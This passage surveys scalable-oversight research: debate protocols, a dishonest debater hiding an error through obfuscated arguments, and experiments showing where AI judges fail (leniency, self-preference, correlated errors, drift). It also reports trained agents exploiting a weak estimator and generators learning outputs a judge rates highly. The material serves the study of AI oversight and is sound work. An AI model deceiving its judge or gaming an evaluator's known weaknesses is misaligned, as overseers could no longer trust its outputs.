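"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument on which the debaters think the decision depends, not a full comparison of the two places.

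Irving and colleagues analysed the game by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. On its own, this judge can settle problems that are solvable in polynomial time. If one debater may show it a certificate, it can settle problems in NP. If the opponent may then reply, it can settle questions of the form "is there a proposal to which no objection succeeds?" Each extra turn adds another layer, and with polynomially many turns the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, provided that both sides play optimally. This works because every PSPACE problem is equivalent to asking who wins some game of polynomial length. The judge only has to score one finished game, just as a Go novice can count the points at the end without being able to choose a master's moves.

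Debate can solve the same class of problems as Shamir's interactive proofs, but it still works when the judge relies on an oracle, because the debaters can narrow their dispute to a question the judge can ask the oracle directly.

### From a million steps to one

The narrowing works by repeated halving. Suppose Alice has processed a ledger of 1,048,576 transactions and states a final balance that Bob says is wrong.

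1. Alice states the balance at the midpoint, after 524,288 transactions.
2. If Bob thinks the midpoint balance is wrong, he challenges the first half. If he accepts it, he challenges the second half, since the mistake must come later.
3. They repeat this with the half that Bob chose.

After 10 rounds the dispute covers 1,024 transactions, and after 20 rounds it covers one. Both sides accept the balance before that transaction and disagree about the balance after it, so the judge does one sum and declares a winner. If Alice's final balance was wrong and Bob has done the sums, he can always lead the judge to a sum she got wrong. If Alice was right throughout, her sum is correct whichever transaction the dispute reaches, and Bob loses. Doubling the length of the ledger adds only one round.

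The judge can read even less if Alice writes out every step in advance and Bob points to one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. For a computation made of 1,048,576 logic gates, each with two inputs, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob is challenging, one for the value Alice gave it and two for its inputs, or 23 in all. More generally, they prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. For a question whose answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge can't do much better.

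These counts measure how much the judge reads, which may be a poor guide to how long she needs to think. One bit might record whether a clinical trial has a serious flaw, but a specialist could need a day to decide that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 model also gives both debaters unlimited computing power.

### When nobody can find the false step

The ledger debate works because Bob can do the sums himself. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a problem that can arise when he can't. In their tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, according to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of the post. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no fix for it.

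*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Take a number of about 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. A widely used form of encryption relies on this difficulty. Alice claims that the number is prime. She splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. If he guesses, and Alice keeps halving the range he picks, the chance that his range still contains the factor after 20 rounds is about one in a million. The debate would need about 1,000 rounds.

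Alice doesn't know where the error is either. She built the argument without having to find it.

In this case Bob could win by showing the judge the result of the fast test. But he may often have good reason to doubt a conclusion and no demonstration that the judge could follow. The judge also cannot rule for Bob whenever he insists there is an error somewhere, because he could say the same about a sound argument. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem only by assuming optimal play, which here means that Bob can factor enormous numbers.

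### Writing out the whole argument

*Doubly-efficient debate*, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, removes the need for unlimited computing power. Alice has to write out her reasoning in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks it. Since every step is explicit, Bob can find any false step by going through them in order. An honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is, so a person judging a debate about a contract might need to read only a few sentences.

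People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the theory also covers judgements that are partly random. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study as flawed. She has to state how likely a human reader is to agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks many readers, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

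Randomness gives Alice a new way to cheat, which Irving and colleagues noted in 2018. She could choose the outcome of each uncertain step so that every step looks plausible but the conclusion is very unlikely. To prevent this, each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the part after the decimal point. The result is random as long as at least one debater is honest.

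The number of human judgements the random version needs depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in people's answers. If shifting the probability of every human answer by one percentage point can shift the probability of the conclusion by at most K points, the number of judgements grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, Alice's stated probability has to be within about 1/600 of the truth, and settling one objection takes roughly 20 million human answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants for a proof, and a practical system could tolerate much more error, but the theorem is still far from a usable estimate of how many judgements a real evaluation would need.

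The more basic restriction is that there must be a complete argument that a person could check, given enough time. Alice must also be able to produce that argument and to predict human judgements accurately. For a very strong system, these requirements may rule out the answers that evaluators most need help with.

### Betting on where the error is

*Prover–estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets Alice leave most of the argument unwritten, as in the halving game, but Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely various combinations of them are to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong, in proportion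 to how far off his estimate is. The game continues with the claim she picked, until a person judges the last one.

In the earlier example of a number that isn't prime, suppose Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob says that the number has no chance of being prime, that exactly one of Alice's claims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for a claim she picks at random, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's statements are also consistent, because the number can't be prime if exactly one claim is false. Alice can profit only if she knows something about the ranges that Bob doesn't, and in an obfuscated argument she has no such knowledge.

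Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average winnings low using comparable computing power. However, the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of claims at each level. For ten claims, that factor is about a billion. The method is therefore plausible only if Alice splits each claim into very few parts.

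The same tactic lets a dishonest Bob attack a true argument. Suppose all ten of Alice's claims are true, and Bob again says that exactly one is false. He is only 10 percentage points off on each claim but completely wrong about the conclusion. Alice can bet against him, but she wins only a small amount. To limit this, the theory requires the argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ. An argument that needs all ten claims to be true has ρ = 10. A claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared.

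The value of ρ determines how many debates training needs to distinguish honesty from dishonesty. Suppose a debate has six levels with ten claims at each. If Bob had to find errors by guessing, he would catch one error in about a million debates. With ρ = 4, the number of debates needed is on the order of 4⁶, or 4,096, but with ρ = 10 it is again about a million. A mathematical proof is therefore a poor fit for prover–estimator debate, because every step must be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

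The protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) tends to reject unstable arguments even when they are correct. For an evaluator, this is a safer mistake than accepting false ones. Beth Barnes, commenting on the post that presented the work, was impressed by the formal result but doubted that it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her doubt seems right, since the judge still can't tell an obfuscated argument from a true but fragile one.

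The proof also needed checking. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and they are now co-authors.

### Doing without the second prover

Chen and colleagues object to debate for a different reason. Debate requires two equally capable systems with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, and the researchers doubt that developers can count on this. They therefore ask when a single prover can convince a judge about a computation that relies on human judgement or some other oracle.

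Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no interactive proof works for every computation with an oracle, so a judge can't always check a stronger system with a single prover. For example, when the oracle is human judgment, a conclusion might depend on a million human answers. If any one wrong answer would reverse the conclusion, the judge has to check all of them.

Chen and colleagues found a way around this for conclusions that stay the same when a small share of the answers change. In outline, the prover commits to all the human answers it used and proves that the conclusion follows from them, and the judge then checks a random sample of the answers with real people. If reversing the conclusion would take changes to more than 1% of the answers, a dishonest prover has to falsify that many, and 300 random checks would catch at least one false answer about 95% of the time. In the most efficient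 version, the number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the computation, but that version is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

They also give a protocol that needs only one query when the oracle is a simple polynomial. Such an oracle allows the algebraic methods that human judgement had ruled out. A database can be put into this form, but there is no known way to do the same for a person's judgement.

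Each of these protocols that allows for fallible answers needs a conclusion that isn't too sensitive to individual human judgements. Doubly-efficient debate measures this with K, prover–estimator debate uses ρ, and Chen and colleagues use the share of answers that can change. An evaluator can sometimes achieve this by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, but asking more people won't help if they all share the same misconception.

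### How far ahead the stronger system can be

The theorems don't estimate how often a real overseer would succeed against a somewhat more capable system. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tries to estimate this with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict results. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 1 point in every 11 games, or 9%.

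Engels treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and gives each player two ratings, one for general ability and one for the game. The game rating is flat for players too weak to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and becomes flat again once a player has mastered the game. An advantage in general ability may therefore matter less in the game than elsewhere. If each extra point of general ability added only half a point to both players' game ratings, a 400-point gap in general ability would become a 200-point gap in the game, and the weaker side would win about 24% of the time.

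Engels then considers *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. For a debate game with a general gap of 400 points, Engels estimates that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time, and less often against still stronger systems.

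That is much better than 9%, but an evaluator who needs to trust a result can't accept failure in nearly half of cases. The estimate also depends on ratings from particular models and one game, so it is much less certain than a theorem.

### Vague tasks and imperfect players

Debate can reduce a dispute to one small question, but the human judge still has to answer that question correctly. If she is wrong about 1% of small questions, she may be wrong about far more than 1% of debates, because a dishonest debater can steer towards the questions she gets wrong. Irving and colleagues worry that if the judge already believes a false statement, the other side may be unable to change her mind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work when the judge answers some questions incorrectly.

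Even a well-defined dispute may end in a question that the judge barely understands. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1,729. The judge doesn't know the terms, but she may still be able to tell whether the lemma follows from statements that both debaters accept. If Alice loses the point, she can't move on to another lemma, because she said this was the first mistake. The theory assumes that people can reliably judge steps full of words they don't know, but whether they can is an empirical question.

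For many tasks, nobody can write down what would count as a correct answer. A proof that two matrices multiply to give a third leaves nothing to interpret, but "a helpful summary" may mean different things to the person who asks for it and the person who judges it. If two perfect players debated whether a summary was helpful, the result would show what that judge can be persuaded to accept under the given instructions, which may not be what the evaluator wanted to measure.

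Real models also play imperfectly. Irving and colleagues describe how training might go in circles. Debaters that have both learned to be honest could forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one could start lying again and win. The proof for prover–estimator debate shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it requires the true answers at every step, so nobody can use it to train one.

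In theory, an evaluator can tell from Alice's average winnings whether training has worked, because she can score highly against a good Bob only by answering correctly. But if Bob is weak, she can also score highly by exploiting his mistakes. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that trained agents did exploit the estimator's weaknesses in this way, or settled into play that conveyed no information.

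## Experiments that test judges against known answers

The theorems in the last two sections take a judge's error rates as given. To measure them, experimenters collect outputs they already know to be right or wrong, ask a judge for a verdict on each, and count its mistakes. Counting separately for right and wrong outputs gives p, the judge's true positive rate, and q, its true negative rate.

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 language models as judges, using five styles of instruction. The test set had 534 items, most of them a prompt and a chatbot's reply, and one person labelled them all, for example as harmful or harmless. The researchers dropped seven models early because these couldn't reliably put a verdict in a format that a program could read. Of the rest, GPT-4o and several open models with at least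 32 billion parameters matched the labels closely. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may only be disagreements with the person who labelled the items.

### Results on hard questions

Questions with an answer key avoid that problem. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of such questions. DeepScaleR contains 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro contains 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to psychology. The researchers collected 20 answers to each question from each of several generators and checked them against the key. They then showed a judge one right and one wrong answer from the same generator and asked which was better. The judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the right answer both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

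Small open models did little better than guessing without training as judges. Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) scored 28% and Mistral-Small-24B (January 2025) scored 38% on maths answers from the stronger generators. The Mistral model reached 71% after training as a judge. The best score on MMLU-Pro answers from the stronger generators was 57%.

Judges also tend to be lenient. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) asked eleven models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether single answers were correct. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers that every judge accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

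Newer judges can do much better. Those in Zhao and colleagues' citation experiments were at least 93% accurate, though on different material. Percentages like these go out of date within months, but findings about what makes a judge better or worse last longer.

### Judging a newer generator

Singh and colleagues studied how long a trained judge stays useful as generators improve. They divided their generators into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of the DeepScaleR problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. Most of the strong models were also newer. They trained some judges on the weak group's answers and others on the strong group's, then tested both sets of judges on answers from both groups.

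The training used explanations and verdicts written by GPT-4o. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learned to imitate explanations that had led to the right verdict. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned to favour these explanations over ones that had led to the wrong verdict. A third method combined the two. The table gives the percentage of maths pairs that DPO judges got right in both orders, on problems they had not seen in training.

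| Judge | Answers used in training | Tested on weak generators | Tested on strong generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 30.8 | 27.8 |
| | weak | 39.4 | 33.9 |
| | strong | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| | weak, then strong | 40.1 | 37.2 |
| Ministral-8B | none | 33.8 | 29.1 |
| | weak | 56.4 | 54.9 |
| | strong | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| | weak, then strong | 55.3 | 54.8 |
| Mistral-24B | none | 40.8 | 38.0 |
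| | weak | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| | strong | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| | weak, then strong | 66.8 | 66.1 |

All nine judges trained on weaker models' answers (three models, each trained with three methods) did worse on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The untrained judges also did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Both groups dropped by about 3.5 points on average, so most of the trained judges' drop probably reflects that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, whatever the judge's training. Singh and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that the trained judges are not future-proof.

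Comparing two judges on the same strong answers is a better test of whether training goes stale. Judges trained on strong answers beat those trained on weak ones in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The largest gain came from Ministral-8B with the combined method. With about 2,500 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, but the overall pattern could not. On MMLU-Pro, the drops were only 0.1 to 1.8 points and the gains from training on strong answers were 1.3 to 4.4, so a judge may go stale faster in mathematics than in subjects that depend on knowledge.

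In the reverse direction, new judges were fairly accurate on old answers. On the weak generators' maths answers, judges trained on strong answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on weak ones. On MMLU-Pro, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.4 points. An evaluator who replaces an old judge with a refreshed one therefore loses little accuracy on old models, although the scores those models receive may shift.

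Unfamiliar questions caused larger drops. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to questions from their training and on answers to questions they had never seen. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 cases. The largest fall was from 81.3% to 71.1%, for Mistral-24B trained on strong answers with the combined method. Untrained judges scored about the same on both sets of questions, so the unseen questions were not simply harder. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 4.5 points. Anyone who validates a judge on questions from its own training set will therefore overestimate its accuracy, even if the answers are new.

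Retraining a judge from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, in which a judge trained on weak answers gets further training on strong ones. This narrowed the difference between its scores on weak and strong answers, though for Ministral-8B only because the judge got worse on weak answers. On strong answers, judges trained only on strong answers still led by 3.7 to 4.3 points, so the table doesn't support the researchers' claim that continual training largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch. The comparison was also uneven, since the continually trained judges went through the strong answers once and the others three times. More continual training might have worked better.

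The test also left out the hardest questions, those that a generator always got wrong, where a judge's help would be most valuable. To make a pair from a question, the generator had to get it right at least once and wrong at least once in 20 attempts.

### Telling similar systems apart

Developers often use judges to compare two versions of the same model, which may differ only slightly. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual way of validating a judge predicts how well it makes such comparisons. Most benchmarks that use AI judges are presented as reliable because their rankings match those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Those rankings include models of very different ability, which are easy to rank.

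The researchers measured how well rankings agreed using Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They calculated it first for all pairs and then only for pairs with close scores. For the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark, τ was 0.87 over all pairs, so about 93% of pairs were in the same order as in Chatbot Arena. For models within two points of each other, a typical size for a published improvement, τ was 0.20, so about 60% of pairs were in the same order as in Chatbot Arena, compared with 50% expected by chance. τ fell from 0.77 to 0.21 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, and from 0.79 to 0.35 on MT-Bench.

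Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's preferences, not against an answer key, and its rankings are least certain for models that are close together. Some of the disagreement may therefore be noise in the human votes. Even so, a two-point gain on AlpacaEval is very little evidence that people would prefer the new model.

Part of the problem is that AlpacaEval scores a model by how often its answers beat those of one fixed reference model. If the reference is much better than two models, both will lose nearly every time and the scores won't separate them. Xu, Gaur and colleagues showed that this happens with human judges too. They used 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena to rank models by their wins against a single reference. For each of the ten references they tried, the correlation with the full ranking was below 0.6, although smaller samples of votes must account for some of the low correlation.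 They recommend a reference close in ability to the models under test, which means replacing it as models improve.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the comparisons harder in a different way. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges compared every pair in both orders, and their verdicts were inconsistent about three times as often in the hard version. Even the best judges tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Inconsistency fell by 16% when the judge wrote its own marking criteria first. People contradicted themselves on about a third of complex comparisons, so they weren't a much better standard.

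### Does solving a problem help in judging it?

Evaluators often choose the model with the best benchmark scores as their judge, assuming that a model that is good at a task will also be good at judging it. According to Lin and colleagues, Tan and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two abilities in 2025, but Zeng and colleagues argued the same year that a model can have one without the other.

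At first, Lin and colleagues' own results seemed to support Tan. Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better judges. Each model also judged far better on questions it could answer itself. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Llama 3.1 405B's F1 score, which accounts for both false acceptances and false rejections, was 89% on those questions and 33% on the others.

That comparison is misleading, because a question that one model finds easy is usually easy for others too. Suppose a judge accepts every answer without reading it. Its accuracy will equal the generator's, which might be 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones. The judge will therefore tend to be more accurate on questions it finds easy to answer, even though it uses no knowledge to judge them. Real judges are lenient enough for this effect to matter.

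To remove the effect, Lin and colleagues calculated the correlation between solving a question and correctly judging an answer to it, controlling for whether that answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and it never reached 0.5. Judges often accepted wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they could answer themselves. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 were right only about 60% of the time in such cases. GPT-4 made the same mistake in Zheng and colleagues' maths test in 2023.

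These findings are compatible. A more capable model will probably be a better judge on average, so Tan's result is useful for choosing between models. But a judge's ability to solve a particular problem is weak evidence that its verdict on someone else's answer is right. Singh and colleagues' results also suggest that judging is partly a separate skill, since training on verdicts roughly doubled Ministral-8B's accuracy at judging strong maths answers, though the training may also have improved the model's mathematics.

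Lin and colleagues also tried the remedy that had helped GPT-4, having judges solve the problem first and compare the answer with their own solution. The correlation between solving and judging rose by 0.35 on average. Some of that increase is automatic, because a judge that marks by its own answer will tend to be right when that answer is right. On MMLU-Pro, the verdicts themselves improved only for models that could answer more than about half the questions. Weaker judges were more likely to compare a correct answer with a wrong one of their own. This method offers little help at the frontier, where the judge may be unable to solve the problem.

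### Self-preference and shared errors

A judge that gives its own answers high marks may be biased, or its answers may really be better. Questions with known answers can distinguish these explanations. If a judge accepts 40% of its own wrong answers but only 20% of other models' wrong answers to equally hard questions, the difference can't come from quality. Singh and colleagues never trained a judge on answers from the model it was built on, because earlier research they cite found that models can recognize and favour their own writing.

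Using a different model as the judge may not be enough. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes. To show this, they needed a measure of similarity that doesn't just reflect accuracy, because two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake.

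Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, compares the agreement between two models with the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. When both were wrong, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time, which adds 1.3 percentage points and brings the expected agreement to 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 85% of questions, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.57, compared with zero for unrelated mistakes.

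An older measure called error consistency also adjusts for accuracy, but it records only whether each model was right or wrong. The version in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so two models that nearly chose the same answer count as more alike than two whose probabilities were far apart.

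Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them on this measure, and The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* reports that the effect remained after the researchers accounted for real differences in performance. Similar models may also share a style that the judge scores highly, so this doesn't establish the cause, but shared errors alone could produce the effect. Suppose two generators are both right 80% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of good answers from each. The judge catches 70% of the mistakes made by the generator unlike it, but only 40% of those made by the similar one. It then gives the unlike generator a score of 82% and the similar one 88%, though they are equally accurate.

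The problem may be getting worse. Goel and colleagues found, across more than 100 open models, that as models became more capable, their mistakes became more similar to those of equally capable models from other developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) separately found that larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures and developers differed, and that this affected their use as judges. Some of the similarity may come from faulty answer keys, because two models that give the same correct answer appear to share a mistake if the key is wrong. This matters more as models improve and a smaller share of their apparent errors is real.

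### Why nine judges may be worth fewer than two

Evaluators often use a panel of judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. How well this works depends on how closely the errors are related. Suppose each of n judges gives a score equal to the true quality plus an error. The errors average zero, all have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

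σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the errors were independent, it would be σ²/n. The panel therefore carries as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.5, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. Two judges with a correlation of only 0.1 would also be worth about 1.8, at less than a quarter of the cost.

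The formula covers errors that average out to zero over many outputs. A panel does not correct a bias that all its members share. Every judge in Lin and colleagues' MMLU-Pro test was too lenient, so a panel of all eleven would be too lenient as well.

Panels of judges improved performance by up to 15% in Feng, Wang and colleagues' tests. But those tests measured whether verdicts were consistent, and a panel can become more consistent by averaging out random variation while keeping the errors its members share. For the same reason, the unanimous panel in Marro and colleagues' protocol is convincing only to the extent that its members differ. An evaluator with some known answers can measure how strongly the judges' errors correlate and choose the judges whose errors overlap least.

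### When the judge changes

Drift can occur when someone edits the judge's instructions, as in Huyen's example, when an evaluator switches to a newer judge, or when the provider alters the judge without changing its name. Random variation between runs can also look like drift.

Zhu and Zhang (2026) ended their original study in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* because this random variation was too large. They wanted to know whether a model could tell from the first steps of a solution whether the final answer would be right. Before starting, they registered how reliable the judge had to be for the study to continue. Repeated rankings in the same session needed a correlation of at least 0.90 but reached only 0.40. Identical requests sent the next day needed an agreement level of 0.99 but reached only 0.78. The researchers found nothing wrong with the delivery or format of the requests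 across 52,988 logged attempts.

A follow-up experiment tested whether the provider had changed the model overnight. Agreement between identical requests was 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 on different days. If the model had changed, agreement across days should have been clearly lower, but the judge was about as unstable within an afternoon. The likely cause is that providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. This can change a close decision even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

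Median agreement at four providers ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so switching providers didn't solve the problem. Running the model on a private server with software designed to prevent the batch effect helped only when the server wasn't busy. Under heavy load, disagreement rose more than eightfold.

The test was unusually demanding because the judge had to put ten candidates in exact order, and some of the differences between them were millions of times smaller than the noise. A judge that only has to pass or fail clearly good and bad answers should be much more stable. But evaluators can't assume this, and the technical information that providers send with each response didn't predict stability. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that their requirements could not be met.

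The remedy for drift is an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with known verdicts that the evaluator has the judge grade again whenever the judge might have changed. Suppose 80% of a generator's outputs are good. In January, the judge accepts 90% of good outputs and rejects 80% of bad ones, so the generator scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76%. By July, the judge accepts 95% of good outputs but rejects only 70% of bad ones, so the same generator scores 82%. Without anchors, the evaluator could mistake this six-point rise for an improvement in the generator.

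If half the anchors are good and half are bad, the judge's acceptance rate on them rises from 55% to 62.5%, so the judge has changed. The evaluator should use the anchors to estimate the judge's new p and q and then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction, which gives (0.82 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 80%. The same calculation gives 80% for January, so the generator hasn't improved. She shouldn't just subtract the 7.5-point rise from the new score, because the share of good outputs is different in the anchors than in the generator's outputs.

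Before using anchors to look for drift, the evaluator should have the judge grade them several times on the same day to see how much the verdicts vary by chance. She also needs enough anchors to estimate p precisely. With 200 good anchors and a judge that accepts 90% of them, the standard error is about two percentage points. The anchors must stay private, because a judge that has trained on them will do better on them than on other items.

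A fixed set also becomes outdated because it can't reveal new kinds of mistakes by new generators, including generators that learned during training to produce outputs the judge rates highly. It can still show that the judge has changed, so evaluators need to keep the original anchors while regularly adding newly labelled outputs from the newest models.

### Where nobody knows the answer

All these experiments use questions with known answers, but evaluators increasingly need judges for questions nobody has settled, and a judge's accuracy may not carry over. In Singh and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by up to ten points on new questions of the same type and difficulty. It might fall much further on harder questions without an answer key, and evaluators would have no way to measure the drop. Answer keys can also hide mistakes, because they usually cover only the final answer. A solution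 that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning therefore counts as good, but a proof must be judged entirely on its reasoning.

Swapping the order of two answers can expose some of a judge's errors even without an answer key. If a judge prefers answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first, at least one of its two verdicts must be wrong. A judge that contradicts itself on 24% of pairs is therefore wrong in at least 12% of its verdicts. The test can't put an upper limit on errors, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent even when the longer answer is worse.

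Evaluators can also plant errors in outputs that they can't check completely, then see whether the judge finds them. Zhu and Zhang tried this in 3,060 judgements, using errors of known size. How clearly the judge separated good from bad solutions depended on the type of error, not on its size. Success with one type therefore doesn't reliably predict success with another. Evaluators can plant only mistakes they know how to make, and a stronger generator may make others.

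## Experiments with critique and debate

A critic can sometimes show that an answer is wrong even when nobody knows the right one. Suppose a model claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim holds for every n from 0 to 39, so a few spot checks on small numbers would support it. But at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If a critic finds this counterexample, an adjudicator can confirm it using only arithmetic.

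When an adjudicator rules on one error claimed by a critic instead of on a whole answer, either of them can make a mistake. A bad output passes if the critic overlooks the error or the adjudicator wrongly dismisses the objection. If the critic finds a real error in 80% of bad outputs and the adjudicator upholds 95% of those objections, the true negative rate q is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A good output fails only if the critic raises a false alarm and the adjudicator believes it. If the critic objects to 30% of good outputs and the adjudicator upholds 10% of those objections, 3% fail, so the true positive rate p is 0.97. A careful adjudicator can therefore reject errors that the critic invents but can't make up for errors that the critic misses. Adding critics reduces the misses only if the critics don't all miss the same errors.

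### A benchmark without an answer key

Marro and colleagues built a test on this principle, called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, and tried it in mathematics with eight models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 fields, and the other seven attempted it, which made 2,464 question–answer pairs. In each pair, A is the model that wrote the question and B is the model that answered it.

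1. A answers its own question. B can attack that answer or claim that the question is badly posed. If the attack succeeds, the question drops out.
2. B answers the question. If B gives up, A wins.
3. A either accepts B's answer, in which case B wins, or attacks it with a witness.
4. A and B can argue about the attack for up to five turns each.
5. The other six models vote on whether the attack is right. A unanimous verdict stands. If the vote is split, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decides.

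One question was about compact operators, a kind of infinite-dimensional matrix. B's answer gave the formula for one measure of an operator's size, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, but called it the trace norm, which is a different measure. A pointed this out and B conceded. The rest of the panel upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 voted to reject it, even though it described the objection as valid in its explanation. The claim therefore went to a person, who had to compare two definitions and could ignore most of the answer.

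An answer counts as correct, or *critique-resilient*, if no critic in a chosen set produces a witness against it, or against the question, that the adjudicator upholds within a fixed budget of effort. Correctness therefore depends on the critics and the budget. In the experiment, the only critic of each answer was the model that had written the question. This critic could also object that an answer was too obscure to check, and the answering model lost if the adjudicators agreed.

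Marro and colleagues convert the wins and losses into ratings with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model similar to the one behind Elo ratings:

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

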